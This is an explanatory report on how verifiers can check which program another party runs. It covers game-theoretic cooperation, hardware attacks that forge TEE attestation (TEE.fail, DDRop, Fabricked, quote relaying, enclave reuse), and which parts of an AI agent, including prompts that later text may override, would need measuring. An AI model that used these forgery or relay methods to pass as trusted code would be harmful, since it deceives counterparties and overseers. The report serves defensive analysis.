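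If a vote alone can approve new code, whoever controls the majority can change the code for everybody, including those who voted against it. The majority may also be fake. In the Tornado Cash takeover, the attacker created 1.2 million votes, more than all the legitimate ones combined.

A waiting period protects people who don't control the vote. Suppose that Alice has money in a contract that accepts a new program seven days after approval. If she dislikes the program, she can withdraw during that week. This protects her only under certain conditions:

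- She, or someone she trusts, watches the contract for proposals.
- She can read the new code from the first day. Under a rule like Apple's, which allows up to 90 days, the wait could end before anyone had seen the program.
- Withdrawing takes less than seven days.
- Shortening the waiting period, or replacing the contract that enforces it, also requires a seven-day wait.

An urgent repair also has to wait a week, and anyone who reads it during that time can find the flaw it fixes. Projects could let a small committee skip the wait, but then the committee could also install a harmful program without notice. A safer rule lets the committee remove a hash immediately but still makes new hashes wait. A hostile committee can then stop everyone from cooperating by removing hashes, but it can't make Alice trust a program she has had no chance to read.

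An enclave that uses such a list also needs proof that its copy of the ledger is recent. The owner of the machine controls the enclave's internet connection and could give the enclave an old copy, in which a withdrawn hash is still on the list.

### What flexibility does to a promise

CliqueBot can safely cooperate because its partner can't switch to another program without breaking the match. Suppose A and B instead check only who signed the other's program, and each signs its own. Just before the game, B signs a program that always defects. A's check still succeeds because it tests who signed the program, not what the program does, so A cooperates and B gets 5 points. A can do the same, so if both players think this through, they both defect and get 1 point each.

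If an outside developer signs both programs, B can't make the switch alone, but cooperation then depends on the developer having no reason to favour either side. B gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, so it could offer the developer up to 2 points for a special release. A developer that runs its own agents may favour them without a bribe.

Whether the flexibility is worth this risk depends on how much is at stake in one round. Suppose that A and B play once a day, a patch comes out every month, and B always installs it a week after A. With exact matching, they fail to cooperate on 84 days a year, and each loses 2 points on each of those days, or 168 in all. With a signer check they lose none of this, but A gets 0 points a day instead of 3 while B runs a harmful release that the developer has signed. A would do better with exact matching only if there were more than 56 such days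 in a year. However, if one round is worth as much as all the others in the year together, A loses far more from a single harmful release during that round than it would have lost from the patches.

A waiting period keeps more of an exact hash's guarantee. If adding a hash to the list takes at least seven days, A can check that no change is pending and then play any game that ends within the week. For that game, the list is as fixed as an exact hash. The waiting period doesn't help in the same way with promises that have to last for months, because the list may change several times before they end. A then has to watch each change and be able to leave.

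The table compares these arrangements with an exact hash:

| What replaces the exact hash | What the verifier checks | Who can change the code without asking | How a bad change would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (exact hash)** | The measurement | Nobody | The match fails |
| **Signer identity** | The key, product number and security version | Whoever holds the signing key | Someone compares the exact hashes or notices the damage |
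| **Signed PCR values** | The vendor's signature on the current PCR value | The operating system's vendor | Someone examines the release or notices the damage |
| **Transparency log** | The measurement and a proof that it is in the log | Whoever can add releases to the log | Outsiders examine the release, perhaps weeks later |
| **Semantic attestation** | The virtual machine's hash and the results of its checks | The program's developer or the machine's owner | The program breaks a rule that someone has written down |
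| **Property certificate** | A certificate that the configuration has the property | Anyone whose configuration the certifier approves | Someone disproves the certifier's claim |
| **Vote** | The measurement, against a list on the ledger | Whoever controls the majority | Voters read the code before approving it |
| **Vote and waiting period** | The measurement, against a list on the ledger | Whoever controls the majority, once the wait is over | Anyone reads the code during the wait and can leave in time |

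## Can the proof be forged or redirected?

Whether a verifier checks a hash, a signer or a public log, it needs a genuine quote from the machine it is talking to. Research published since October 2025 shows that an attacker who attaches cheap equipment to a server's memory can produce valid-looking quotes for programs that aren't running. On some AMD servers, attackers could do this with malicious software alone. An attacker can also answer a verifier with a genuine quote from a different machine.

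### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that they could extract attestation keys from Intel servers. They used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory and lets an attacker watch the traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker who recognises repeated values can eventually work out a secret key the processor is using.

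Intel accepted this weakness so that SGX on servers could protect up to a terabyte of memory. SGX on PC processors had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

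The stolen key was the processor's certification key, which certifies the key that signs quotes. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign a quote for any measurement on any computer, even one without a TEE. The processor it came from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, so a verifier that rejected outdated processors would still have accepted the forgery. Checking for an exact hash doesn't prevent this attack, because the forger copies the expected MRENCLAVE into the quote.

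The attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which run many AI models. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own and ran programs, including an interface to a language model, without TEE protection. They didn't need to steal a key from the GPU. The verifier presumably relied on the Intel processor's quote, which the researchers could forge, to show that the GPU belonged to the same machine.

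On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted signing keys that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they don't report extracting the chip's own attestation key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that Intel's SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it. The AMD result is still serious for attestation because a quote often vouches for a program's public key, and anyone with the matching private key can impersonate that program.

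Neither Intel nor AMD is going to repair existing chips. Intel restates in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no mitigation. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, can't change how the processor encrypts memory.

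Intel can stop vouching for a processor whose key has leaked, but only after someone discovers the leak. Until then, a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel server depends on the security of the least protected one.

### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer made from $159 worth of parts, not counting labour and development. It can discard data that the processor writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. Encryption doesn't reveal this because the old contents still decrypt correctly. The processor has no guarantee of freshness, meaning it can't check whether its memory is current.

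On Intel TDX, an attacker can start a virtual machine containing a back door and replace its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signs a report containing the false measurement. The signature is valid because the genuine machine produced it, and the key never leaves the chip. This differs from TEE.fail, in which the attacker steals a key and can then forge quotes anywhere.

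TDX's optional mode with stronger memory protection doesn't prevent this forgery. In the default mode, the attacker can also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the victim's attestation status doesn't change.

DDRop also affects AMD SEV-SNP, where it can interfere with protected virtual machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged attestation only on Intel TDX. They told Intel and AMD before publishing. A full repair would probably require new memory hardware, since the current encryption doesn't check freshness.

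The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and must control the server's ordinary software and firmware. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. Earlier interposers for this type of memory had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. In 2025, KU Leuven announced an interposer for older memory that cost less than 50 euros.

### Fabricked

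The Fabricked attack, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in April 2026, needs no physical access or special equipment. On servers with AMD SEV-SNP, a small security processor sets up a table that controls access to each page of memory. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that malicious motherboard firmware could sabotage this step undetected. The server's operator could then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

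Fabricked requires the attacker to control the motherboard firmware and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. AMD's threat model, its list of the attackers it claims to resist, treats both as untrusted, so AMD had claimed to resist this kind of attack. It had explicitly declined to promise protection against attacks like TEE.fail.

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025. AMD accepted the finding and released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require for each type of processor.

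Verifiers have to check that version themselves. An operator who wants to forge reports has reason not to install the update, and a verifier that compares only the launch measurement will accept the forgeries. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with each security update, so a machine with old firmware shouldn't be able to produce a report that appears to come from an updated one.

The same group found another attack that also goes through the network connecting the chip's components. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows how an attacker can make the security processor write values the attacker chooses. There may be more such flaws.

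### A genuine quote from another machine

When a browser connects to a bank over ordinary TLS, a certificate shows that the server belongs to the bank. Some versions of attested TLS, including Intel's RA-TLS, instead send a quote, which shows what code the server runs but not whose server it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed these protocols formally and found that an attacker could divert a connection to a different server.

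According to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any machine in the world. The attacker can then redirect a connection meant for a particular provider to the compromised machine. TEE.fail is one way to get such a key.

In a relay attack, the attacker passes on a genuine quote, so there is no need to forge one. The usual defence is to tie the quote to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways of doing this during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. None of them prevented relaying, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

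Two of the seven were in use. Meta's AI system tied the quote only to a random number chosen by the client, and an attacker can forward that number to a genuine machine. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, also included the server's public key. This is safer, but it fails if the matching private key leaks through a bug or if someone outside the TEE had a copy from the start.

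CVE-2026-33697 is the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI programs in TEEs. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The flaw's severity is 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the advisory offered measures that reduce the risk but no complete workaround. Cocos AI's own article, *TLS and TEEs*, describes the findings and includes Cocos AI among the affected systems.

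Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the problem lies in how these protocols attach a quote to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but he is right about where this flaw lies. An attacker can still combine the protocol flaw with a hardware weakness. The interposer in TEE.fail extracted a program's private key from an AMD server, and a relay attacker needs such a key against most of these designs.

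Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the quote can depend on a secret from the finished connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes that the client complete most of the handshake but send no private data until the attestation succeeds. The IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) reports that one vulnerable draft standard has been withdrawn, but that its successor still allows relaying. In July, Sardar (2026) listed five more vulnerabilities awaiting disclosure, three of them with a severity of 9.1.

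The exchange between enclaves A and B described earlier is better defended than most of these designs, because its encryption depends on the same one-time keys that the quotes cover. It still fails if one of the secret keys leaks or the attacker can forge quotes. It also doesn't identify the machine that A has reached. If A is meant to cooperate with Bob's copy of CliqueBot, an identical copy owned by someone else will pass the check, and that owner may collect the payoff.

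### When the owner is the attacker

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks because they expect servers to run in guarded data centres. This assumption is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An employee who installed an interposer would risk being caught, and the provider could lose many customers if anyone found out.

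None of this applies if the party being checked owns the machine. Suppose Bob keeps the server that runs his agent in his own office. He can open it whenever he likes, take as long as he needs and keep the result to himself. Here is how the four attacks look from his position:

| Attack | What Bob needs | Does he have it as the owner? | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TEE.fail** | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Yes | Accept only machines in safe custody |
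| **DDRop** | Brief physical access, $159 in parts and control of the host software | Yes | Accept only machines in safe custody |
| **Fabricked** | Control of the firmware and hypervisor | Yes | Require the fixed firmware version |
| **Relaying a quote** | A genuine machine to answer for him and, in most designs, a leaked private key | Yes, apart from the key | Tie the quote to the finished connection |

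Bob also needs a lot of skill, and his time may cost more than the parts. But once he can forge quotes, he can do it in every game he plays, so even modest gains might justify the effort.

Some blockchain networks had already put strangers in Bob's position by letting anyone run a node, anywhere, as long as the node supplied a valid quote. Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, and showed that a dishonest operator could secretly see other people's trades and profit by trading ahead of them. Another network, Secret, shared one master key among all its validators, the nodes that check transactions. Chuang and colleagues could obtain the master key by extracting a private key from one node's enclave, and so break the confidentiality of the whole network.

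According to the Ritual developer, every network that published a response to TEE.fail or WireTap, a similar attack on older memory, either already had further controls on who could join or added them. The users whose situation was most like Bob's therefore no longer treated a valid quote as sufficient.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for another flaw that requires physical access, even though AMD considers the flaw outside its threat model. A company may therefore fix such flaws when a firmware update can do so, but a verifier can't count on this.

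### Proof of custody

If owners can tamper with their own machines, the verifier needs to know who physically controls the server. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, adds this information to ordinary attestation. The organisation that houses the server reads the processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the quote or in the chip maker's certificates.

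This also stops an attacker who has stolen a key from an unprotected server, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the wrong processor. The organisation can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's tests on Intel servers, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The design also covers AMD's and Arm's systems, though Sakurai emulated the Arm hardware because it wasn't yet available.

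Several alternatives exist:

- AMD can give a registered cloud provider a special attestation key, so the quote shows which provider's machine signed it.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign an identifier for its machines, but only for SGX and TDX.
- Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organisations, keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Its members have to witness each machine in person, which makes the register slow to extend.

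All of these require the verifier to trust whoever vouches for the machine's location. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers, so a certificate that Bob signs for the server in his office gives Alice no assurance. Alice and Bob could instead both rent machines from a host that has no stake in their game, and check the host's certificates.

Sakurai argues that proof of custody would also stop diversion and relay attacks, because the necessary keys could leak only through physical tampering. That conclusion depends on leaving software bugs out of the analysis. Sardar and colleagues count a bug in the program as one of the ways a key can leak, and physically securing the machine doesn't prevent that. Using both a custody certificate and a safer connection protocol therefore makes sense.

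De Meulemeester and colleagues also list the authorities compelling a host to give access among the ways an attacker might reach a server. Two firms that both trust a cloud provider may accept this risk, but a foreign government might not.

### Seals and several vendors

Alice might let Bob keep the server if tampering left a visible trace. Sealed cases and cameras can provide one, but someone has to inspect the seals and watch the recordings. If an inspector comes once a month, a forged quote may be accepted for weeks before anyone finds the broken seal. Inspectors also have to check the server before they seal it, because someone could have planted an interposer during delivery.

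Stronger protection would destroy the key when someone tampers with the chip. The Trustless TEE Initiative supports research on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual developer describes a four-year programme for this component alone, so Bob and Alice can't rely on it yet.

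Another approach is to require attestation from several manufacturers, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centres. If an attacker had an independent 10 per cent chance of forging each of two makers' quotes, requiring both would reduce the risk to 1 per cent. But if Bob owns both machines, the chances aren't independent. He can open both cases, and TEE.fail affected Intel and AMD because both used the same kind of memory encryption.

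The NVIDIA result also shows that requiring evidence from two makers adds much less assurance if nothing reliable ties both quotes to the same machine. A verifier that required quotes from both Intel and NVIDIA would have received one forged quote and one genuine quote from somebody else's computer.

Dividing the machines among different custodians is more useful. If three independent hosts run the same program on the same input, Alice can compare the results and notice if one differs. An attacker would have to corrupt all three to make them agree on a false answer. But each host holds a copy of any secret the program uses, and one dishonest host is enough to leak it. The Ritual developer points out that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality.

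### Rivals with no common chip maker

Every quote discussed here depends on a manufacturer's root key. Whoever controls Intel's root key can certify a signing key that isn't inside any Intel chip, and ordinary verifiers will accept quotes signed with that key. Custody certificates don't solve this problem, because a dishonest manufacturer could put any processor's identifier in a false certificate.

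Rival states may be unable to use attestation at all, because it requires trusting the chipmaker. Intel and AMD are American companies, and a Chinese verifier might reasonably worry that the US government could order them to cooperate. An American verifier would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. SC Media reports that even in Germany, a US ally, the Federal Office for Information Security has doubts about whether confidential computing can provide digital sovereignty.

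Suppose A trusts only chips from maker X, and B trusts only chips from maker Y. B will believe a quote about A's program only if a chip from Y signed it, so A has to run its program on hardware it suspects of leaking secrets or altering results. Likewise, B has to run its program on a chip from X, which B doesn't trust.

A could run one copy of its program on each maker's chip and release a decision only if both copies agree. Y's chip then couldn't change A's decision unnoticed, and B would have a quote from a maker it trusts. But Y's chip could still leak A's private data. B would also need to know that A hadn't tampered with Y's chip, so both sides would have to guard the room where it runs.

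Open chip designs might eventually help if each side could confirm that the finished chip matched the design. Smart contracts don't depend on a chip maker, but they suit only small programs whose code and data can be public.

Rivals could also check each other's work on their own computers instead of relying on a common chip. B would choose some of A's past decisions at random, rerun the program on the same inputs and compare the results. If 1 per cent of A's decisions were false, 300 random checks would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of missing them all. B would have to see A's program and inputs, perhaps in a room that neither side could take data out of, and the program would have to give exactly the same result on different hardware. Random checks suit agreements that last for months, but they come too late in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because B discovers the false decision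 only after cooperating.

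## Does a matching hash tell you what a program will decide?

Suppose Alice has a genuine quote from Bob's server, and Bob hasn't tampered with the machine. She knows the hash of his program. To predict what the program will do, she also needs:

- source code that she can connect to the hash, because few people can follow a large program in machine code
- a reason to believe that the source code does what Bob claims
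- the inputs that the program will have when it decides

### From the hash to the source code

Alice can compile the source code herself and hash the result. She will reliably get Bob's hash only if the build is reproducible, which according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* means that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies. Anyone can calculate an enclave's MRENCLAVE this way without an SGX chip, according to *Background* in the documentation for auditee, a tool that checks SGX enclaves against their source code. Alice doesn't need Bob's signing key either, because the signature isn't part of MRENCLAVE.

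Many builds aren't reproducible, and *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists some common reasons. Compilers insert the time, linkers (which join the compiled pieces) record folder names, and a build that runs steps in parallel may put the pieces in a different order each time. Two builds of the same source code may then differ only in a timestamp or a user name. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* describes such differences as probably harmless but warns that tracking them down can take real work.

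Still, reproducible builds are now common in open-source software. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of nixpkgs, a very large software collection, and compared them with the project's original builds. Depending on the snapshot, between 69 and 91 per cent were identical, and the share rose between 2017 and 2023. Embedded build dates accounted for about 15 per cent of the failures. In May 2026, the Linux distribution Debian announced in *bits from the release team* that its software now blocks new packages from moving towards the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and also blocks existing packages that stop being reproducible.

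A matching hash shows that a program was built from particular source code with particular tools. But if Alice and Bob both use a compiler that inserts a back door, they will get the same compromised program and the same hash. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* points out that several independent parties can rebuild a program, agree on the correct result and investigate any copy that differs. Their comparison exposes a dishonest builder, but not a faulty compiler that they all use.

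Arko and Asad of Confidential.ai propose an alternative for builds that are hard to reproduce. The build runs inside a protected virtual machine, which records the hashes of the source code, the tools and the finished program. The machine includes a hash of this record in a quote. Alice checks the quote and compares the hashes without compiling anything. She has to trust the virtual machine, so Confidential.ai makes it reproducible, and she can rebuild it once instead of rebuilding every program. But anyone who can forge quotes, for instance with the equipment used in TEE.fail, can also forge a build record. Arko and Asad exclude such physical attacks. They state that their system proves where a program came from and how it was built, "not software intent".

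### From the source code to its behaviour

In *Understanding Attestation*, Guttman and Ramsdell explain that a verifier can learn from a quote which code controls an enclave, but must separately assume that the code uses its private key only as it should. They call this assumption an attestation rule. Someone has to analyse or test the code to support the rule, and may find that it is false. Guttman and Ramsdell's method works out which rules would be enough to make a system secure, but they stress that it provides no evidence that the rules are true.

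Alice could read the code, but she might miss something, as Tornado Cash's voters missed the self-destruct function. She could also test it, which works well for finding ordinary mistakes but badly for finding a deliberately hidden trap. Suppose Bob's program takes a 64-bit number as input and misbehaves for exactly one value. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding it.

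A proof would cover every input at once. It would be convenient to have a program that could examine any other program and prove or disprove that it behaves well, but a theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice rules this out. East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* gives a precise version. Two programs are equivalent if they finish on exactly the same inputs and, whenever they finish, give the same output. Let S be a set of programs that meets two conditions:

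- If two programs are equivalent, then either both are in S or neither is. Membership therefore depends on what a program computes and not on how someone wrote it.
- At least one program is in S and at least one is not.

Then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is in S. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states this as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". "Completely recursive" means roughly that an algorithm can decide membership.

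To see why, let S be the programs that return "cooperate" on every input, and take any program R that needs no input. Now write this program:

```
decide(x):
    run R
    return "cooperate"
```

If R finishes, this program always cooperates, so it is in S. If R runs forever, the program never returns anything, so it is not in S. An algorithm that could recognise every member of S could therefore determine whether any R finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

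Checking a hash doesn't run into this problem, because the hash depends on a program's text. Adding a space can change whether a program has the hash h without changing what it computes, so the set of programs with hash h fails the first condition. This dependence on text makes an exact match easy to check, but it also means that a match reveals little about behaviour.

### Programs that people can prove correct

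Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, the one-line program `return "cooperate"` always cooperates. Alice can also reject any program that comes without a proof she can check. She will turn away some good programs, but she will accept a bad one only if the proof covers the wrong property or relies on a false assumption.

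Wikipedia's *Rice's theorem* lists several practical approaches. Programmers can annotate their code with the facts that should hold at each point, so a tool can check the steps between them. Abstract interpretation analyses a simplified version of the program and catches many bugs, but may not settle every case. Model checking explores all the states a program can reach, so the number of states must be finite. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but this rarely helps, since a single megabyte has 2^8,388,608 possible states.

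In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) wrote mathematical models of SGX and of Sanctum, a research processor from MIT, and used software to check their proofs about both. They proved that two enclaves have the same measurement if and only if they start in the same state, and that two enclaves give the same outputs if they start in the same state and receive the same inputs at each step.

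In such a proof, the model has to forbid two addresses inside an enclave from referring to the same piece of memory. Otherwise, an attacker could build two enclaves with the same measurement and different behaviour. The proofs apply to the models, not to the chips that Intel sells. They assume that the attacker uses only software and that each enclave does one thing at a time.

### One general, two authorisations

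The assumption that an enclave does one thing at a time excludes a kind of mistake that Swami described at the Black Hat security conference. In *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (2017), Swami imagines that the US government uses an enclave to enforce the rule that two generals must authorise a nuclear launch. When a general's signed authorisation arrives, the enclave checks the signature and then does this:

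```
if this general has not yet authorised:
    add 1 to the count
    mark this general as having authorised
if the count is at least 2:
    launch
```

An attacker who controls the server can launch the missile with one general's signature:

1. The attacker submits the signature, and the count rises to 1.
2. The attacker interrupts the enclave before it marks the general as having authorised. An operating system can interrupt an enclave at any point, and the attacker can start as many copies as it takes to get the timing right.
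3. Instead of letting the enclave continue, the attacker submits the same signature again. The enclave has no record of the general's authorisation, so it raises the count to 2 and launches.

The quote is valid throughout, and the hash matches that of the published program. Each line does what its author meant. A reviewer could easily approve the code, because on most computers nobody is trying to stop a program between two particular lines.

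In another of Swami's examples, a cloud company wanted to use an enclave to create and store customers' keys. The customer first attested the enclave and then sent it commands. Nothing tied the two steps together, so the company could have answered the attestation honestly and then created the keys outside the enclave, where it could read them. The handshake between enclaves described earlier avoids this problem.

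Swami concludes that attestation is necessary but not enough, and that designers have to analyse all the interacting programs as a single system. Swami also checked Intel's own attestation enclaves against three such classes of mistake and found them secure.

### One interpreter, many programs

An enclave may load files, libraries or secrets after the processor has measured it. If these affect what the enclave does, even perfect source code doesn't determine its behavior. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) showed how serious this can be for SCONE, a system for running ordinary software in SGX enclaves. A SCONE enclave could contain just the interpreter that runs Python programs, and then all programs that used the same interpreter had the same measurement.

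Suppose a customer wants to run a Python program on a rented server. A verification service holds the program's settings and secret keys and releases them only to an enclave with the right measurement. The owner of the server can steal them like this:

1. The owner starts the genuine Python interpreter in an enclave, but gives it the owner's own script. The script asks the processor for reports containing any data the owner chooses.
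2. Outside the enclave, the owner runs an impostor program, which connects to the verification service with its own public key.
3. The service asks for a quote that covers this key.
4. The impostor gets a report from the script with the key in it, and the Quoting Enclave turns the report into a quote.
5. The quote is genuine and the measurement is correct, so the service sends the secrets to the impostor.

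Gregor and colleagues call this a reuse attack. It doesn't require a flaw in the processor. The impostor took 75 lines of code, and the script took 33 lines of Python and 76 of C. Tying the quote to the connection doesn't help, because the attacker controls what the attested enclave puts in the quote. The attack also worked on JavaScript programs in SCONE and on another system, SGX-LKL. Gregor and colleagues say virtual machines protected by AMD SEV or Intel TDX have a similar problem if they load shared data or libraries after they start.

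If all the settings were part of the measured code, the hash would cover them, but the operating system could read any secrets among them. SGX-LKL let each enclave receive its settings only once, and only from a party with the right key. But the key was itself a setting, so an attacker could replace it.

Gregor and colleagues solve this with an enclave that can be attested only once. Before the enclave starts, the verification service creates a random token. The server adds one more page to the enclave, containing the token and the identity of the service. The processor measures this page with the rest, so an attacker can't change it without changing MRENCLAVE. The enclave accepts settings only from that service, and the service accepts each token only once, so an attacker can't get a second set of secrets with a used token.

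Every such enclave has a different MRENCLAVE, so the service has to work out the expected value each time. It saves the state of the SHA-256 computation just before the final page, then adds the page and finishes the hash, which takes 32 microseconds. The whole procedure adds about 26.3 milliseconds to each start. Gregor and colleagues compared three workloads with and without the protection:

| Workload | Added running time |
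|---|---|
| **A simple Python program** | 1.03% |
| **Image classification with OpenVINO** | 2.49% |
| **Training an image classifier with PyTorch** | 13.2% |

They call the overhead negligible, which is fair for the first two workloads. But the PyTorch overhead is surprisingly high for a change that mainly affects start-up.

This solution would break a CliqueBot, because two single-use copies of the same program have different measurements, and a copy that accepted only its own MRENCLAVE would reject the other. It would have to use the other copy's token to calculate the measurement it should expect. The design also assumes that whoever checks the enclave supplies the enclave's settings. That suits a customer who rents a server, but when Alice checks Bob's agent, Bob chooses the settings. She would need a measurement that covered them, or a program that reported them truthfully.

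### Same hash, different choices

The results that Subramanyan and colleagues proved suggest a way to write down what determines a program's choice:

```
choice = f(code and initial data, inputs, random numbers)
```

If two measurements match, the first item is the same for both programs, but the other two can differ. Subramanyan and colleagues treat everything an enclave reads from outside its own memory as input that an attacker may control.

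Take a program that learns whether it moves first or second in the prisoner's dilemma:

```
if the other program's hash differs from mine: defect
if I move first: cooperate
if I move second: defect
```

Alice and Bob both run it, so the hashes match and both copies follow the same rule. But if Alice's copy learns that it moves first and Bob's copy learns that it moves second, Alice's copy cooperates and Bob's defects, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 5.

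It is worse if the players really move at the same time and each owner tells the program its position. Then these are the payoffs for Alice and Bob:

| | Bob tells his copy "first" | Bob tells his copy "second" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells her copy "first"** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice tells her copy "second"** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This has the same structure as the original prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Bob does, Alice gains by telling her copy "second", and the same is true for Bob. Both copies defect, although each has correctly verified that the other has identical code.

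The copies could include their positions in their quotes and stop unless one is first and the other second. That prevents both owners from claiming to be second, but doesn't decide who gets the better position. A joint coin toss could settle this, but it would give each owner 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Even then, the owner who loses the toss might switch off the server, because an enclave can't force its owner to keep it running. The simplest solution is for Alice to read the source code and refuse any program whose choice depends on its position.

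Stored data can also make identical programs behave differently, as it did in the joint pot, and so can random numbers. If a program cooperates with a probability of 90 per cent, two copies that draw their numbers independently both cooperate in 81 per cent of games. In 18 per cent, exactly one of them defects. Sometimes the designer wants the copies to differ. For example, two copies of a key-management enclave should create different keys in response to the same command. But Swami found that both copies could accept the same counter value and use it to encrypt their different keys, which is dangerous because the encryption method requires a new value each time.

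### Different hashes, same choices

These two programs take the partner's previous move as their input, which is always either "cooperate" or "defect":

```
Program P:
    return last_move

Program Q:
    if last_move = "defect": return "defect"
    otherwise: return "cooperate"
```

There are only two possible inputs, so anyone can check every case. Both programs return "cooperate" after cooperation and "defect" after defection. They always make the same choice, but their hashes differ.

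Suppose that Alice runs P and Bob runs Q, and each server plays only with a partner whose program has the same hash as its own, and defects against everyone else. The servers reject each other and get 1 point each per round. If both had run P, or both had run Q, they could have cooperated from the start and got 3 points each per round. Each server therefore loses 2 points a round, even though P and Q would make the same choice in every situation.

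The check creates the only real difference between the two programs. If each program includes the check, they no longer compute the same function, because one accepts partners that run P and the other accepts partners that run Q. The same happens to two builds of one program that differ only in their build date.

Alice could add Q to her list after checking that it agrees with P. This is easy with two inputs, but there is no general method, because the set of programs equivalent to P meets both conditions of Rice's theorem. She has to find a separate argument for each program or ask its developer for a proof.

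An exact match therefore shows that two programs have the same code, but programs with different code can also make the same decisions. A match is also no evidence that those decisions are good. Two copies of a program that always defects will pass every check of each other's hashes and get 1 point each.

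## What would have to be measured in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out a task over many steps. If Bob's program is an agent, most of its behaviour comes from the model's weights, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and from text it reads while it runs, rather than from its source code.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's companies have agreed to warn each other about cyberattacks, and Bob's agent decides each time whether to share a report. Each company would rather receive reports than send them. The agent reads Bob's standing instructions, looks up earlier dealings with Alice, asks a model what to do and acts on the answer. Before Alice sends anything, she wants to know what kind of agent Bob is using.

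### Eight parts of an agent

At least eight parts can change the agent's decision:

| Part | Can Bob's machine hash it at launch? | How often does it change? | What does a match leave open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Yes | When someone retrains or fine-tunes the model | How the model will respond to a given text |
| **Numerical precision** | Yes, with the weights or the settings | When the operator wants to save memory or money | Rounding differences between types of chip |
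| **Inference software** (the code that runs the model) | Yes | With each release, often within weeks | Effects of the chip and of other requests on the server |
| **System prompt** (the developer's standing instructions) | Yes | At any time, even for a single task | Whether later text overrides the instructions |
| **Tools** | Local ones yes, remote ones no | Local ones with each release, remote ones without notice | What the tools return |
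| **Memory** | Only its contents at launch | After almost every task | Everything the agent has stored since |
| **Sampling settings** | Yes | At any time, even for a single request | Which answer the random draw picks |
| **Remote model** | No, only its name and address | Whenever the provider chooses | Which model answers, and how |

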